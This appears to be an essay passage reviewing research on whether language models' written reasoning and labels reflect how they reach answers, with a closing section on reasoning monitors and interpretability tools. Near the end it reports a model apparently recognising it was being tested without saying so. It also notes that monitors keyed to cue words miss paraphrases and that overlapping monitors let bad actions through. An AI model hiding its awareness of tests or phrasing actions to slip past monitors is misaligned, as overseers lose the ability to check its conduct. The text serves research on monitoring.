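A model's labels are easier to inspect than its features, but checking them against an answer key has the same weakness. Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, discusses social scientists who use language models to label texts, for example by the moral values the texts express. These researchers usually accept a model if its labels agree with people's. Pita argues that agreement shows the model is consistent with people, but not that it applies the labels' definitions.

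People and models can even agree because they make the same mistake. In one study that Pita reviews, Matz and colleagues asked ChatGPT and human raters to judge attraction from transcripts of speed dates. ChatGPT's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.21 to 0.35, but each set correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the daters had exchanged contact details. ChatGPT and the raters both took negative words as a sign of rejection, although such words weakly predicted attraction in these conversations.

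Pita proposes splitting a label into yes-or-no questions that follow from its definition. The model answers each one and quotes the words that support its answer, then an explicit rule combines the answers. Pita outlines this method for moral values and doesn't test it, but it also applies to physics. Suppose a 1 kg lump of clay moving at 4 m/s hits a stationary 3 kg block on a frictionless floor and sticks to it. A model would have to answer whether any energy of motion turns into heat or deformation before labelling the problem "conservation of energy". Some does when the clay squashes, so the label is wrong. The right principle is conservation of momentum, which gives a speed of 1 m/s after the collision, while equating the energy of motion before and after gives 2 m/s.

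Answering the questions would have revealed the novice's mistake, because he would have had to look past the word "energy". But a model's answers may not be the reason for its label, since it could choose the label first and find supporting quotations later. Pita acknowledges that a process open to inspection can still be the wrong one.

### Does the written reasoning affect the answer?

If a model would have given the same answer without its stated reason, that reason is a poor guide to the model's next answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how much a model's answer depends on the text of its solution. They took problems that a model had solved correctly in at least three steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. A model that depends on the corrupted step should get the answer wrong.

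The table shows how often that happened, with the model's usual accuracy in brackets. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

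Gemma and Llama followed the corrupted step more often on tasks they found harder. DeepSeek's model, which learned from the output of a reasoning model, followed it much less often, and its rates were less closely related to its accuracy. The rates for BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high. Two people checked a random sample of the continuations and found a rate of 24% on that benchmark, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. They found 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so the order of the three benchmarks stayed the same.

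The kind of corruption matters too. On multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, changing a number misled Gemma in 64.5% of attempts, while inserting a false statement misled it in 18.6%.

Jia and Mu call the reasoning on easy problems "decorative" because the model reaches the right answer even when one step is corrupted. That is one possible reading, but the model could still use the problem and the intact steps before the error. A student who finds a wrong number in their notes, rereads the question and carries on correctly is still using the notes. Jia and Mu tried to separate silent recoveries from explicit corrections, but the share counted as silent ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions they gave the language model that did the labelling.

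They also make clear that the experiment tests only whether the text influences the answer, not whether it describes the computation that produced the answer. A model might solve an easy problem by a sound internal method and write an equally sound explanation that played no part in the result.

The same technique could test whether the principle a model names affects its answer. In a solution to the clay problem, a researcher could replace "by conservation of momentum" with "by conservation of energy" and let the model continue. If the model then gives 2 m/s, the name affects the answer. If it still uses the momentum equation and gives 1 m/s, either the name was only a label or the model detected the mistake and disregarded it.

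### What a model encodes and what it writes

A model's hidden states may also contain information that contradicts its explanation. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) looked for this using mathematics problems that have no solution. One asks how many licence plates have two different letters followed by two different digits, "and the two letters must be the same". Llama-3.1-8B allowed 26 choices for the first letter and one for the second, and answered 1,170. Yet a probe on its hidden states classified the problem as unsolvable.

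The researchers used 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions, which lack a necessary fact or contain a contradiction. They trained two probes on the hidden states of seven models while the models wrote their solutions. The "knowledge" probe predicted whether a problem was solvable, and the "verbalization" probe predicted whether the model would treat it as unsolvable in its text.

The first probe scored between 0.66 and 0.87 and the second between 0.83 and 0.94. Each score is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would give 0.5. The two probes used clearly different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.26 to 0.65.

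Calling the first direction "knowledge" overstates what it captures, because the researchers trained the probe on the true answer, not on what the model believed. Deleting a fact or adding a contradiction can also make a sentence read oddly, and the probe may partly be detecting that oddness.

| Test | Evidence for the "knowledge" direction |
|---|---|
| 1. Stays when the cover story changes | Partial: the probe worked on problems outside its training set, but the researchers didn't rewrite problems with new cover stories |
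| 2. Goes when the structure changes | Moderate: scores of 0.66 to 0.87 on problems and their altered versions |
| 3. Absent when only the cue is present | Doubtful: a hint in the instructions changed many of its classifications |
| 4. Alters the solution | Yes in two Qwen3 models, no in Gemma 4 and Llama 3.1 |

The third row comes from an experiment in which the researchers told the models that an unsolvable problem was very likely unsolvable. This hint changed only the verbalization probe's classification in 27% to 55% of cases and only the knowledge probe's in 8% to 13%. Xiros and colleagues conclude that the hint mainly affects what models write. But in other cases it changed both classifications, and counting those, the knowledge probe's classification changed in 15% to 30% of cases, although the problems were the same. The hint may have led the models to search further and find the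 contradiction, or the probe may simply respond to mentions of unsolvable problems.

The positive result in the fourth row also needs qualifying. When the researchers pushed Qwen3-4B's hidden states strongly along the verbalization direction, or along both directions together, the model refused to solve roughly 60% to 80% of the solvable problems, up from 1%. It had become more likely to call any problem unsolvable, much as boosting a "wait" feature makes a model write "wait" more often. When they pushed only at tokens where the knowledge probe already indicated an unsolvable problem, the model avoided most of these mistakes and still rejected more of the unsolvable problems. In Gemma and Llama, the same intervention changed the hidden states but had no detectable effect on how often the models declined to answer.

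### Relying on explanations and monitors

Someone who wants the answer to one problem often doesn't need to know whether the explanation describes how the model reached it. The momentum solution to the clay problem is correct if its conditions hold and its algebra is right, and a reader can check both.

A teacher who wants to know whether the model will solve the next problem needs to check more than one explanation. Changing the problem helps show whether the explanation reflects what the model does more generally. A problem about a railway wagon that couples to three others has a new cover story but needs the same principle as the clay problem. If the clay instead hits a spring bumper and bounces off without losing energy, the wording is similar but the solution also needs energy conservation. A model that names the right principles for all three problems and uses them in its equations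 deserves more trust than one that has only explained the first fluently.

Whether a model's reasoning can be trusted matters more when people use it to supervise the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. It cautions that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

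Jia and Mu see a dilemma for monitors that read a model's reasoning. On easy tasks the text has little influence on the answer, so it is uninformative, while on hard tasks the model follows an error in the text before anyone can step in. The second concern is too pessimistic for many uses, because a monitor that reads the whole solution before anyone acts on the answer can still catch the error. The danger is greater for an agent that acts while it reasons, for example by sending an email halfway through.

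Written reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces are harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain models' inner workings completely to working on tools for current safety work. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, which Smith and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

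Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe one such tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of a model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct the hidden state from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the tool to find cases in which the model seemed to recognize that it was being tested but didn't say so.

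The training rewards descriptions that help the second copy reconstruct the hidden state, whether or not they are true. The tool might describe a hidden state as "applying conservation of energy" only because the word "energy" appears in the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their case studies with other methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now uses tools that turn internal activity into text to monitor its deployed models, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

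The four tests apply to such monitors as well. A monitor for whether a model thinks it is being tested should work on both a coding task and a customer's email, and it should not flag a student's request for help with a test. Ma and colleagues' counterexamples correspond to a monitor's two kinds of error. The monitor would raise a false alarm on ordinary text that contains the right cue words, and it would miss a paraphrase that lacks them.

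Adding a second monitor helps only if it misses different cases from the first. If a monitor of the text and a monitor of the hidden states each miss 20% of bad actions, and their errors are independent, only 4% get past both. If both monitors depend on the same words, up to 20% can still get past both. Engineers could estimate the overlap by rewriting known bad cases without the usual words and counting how many neither monitor catches.
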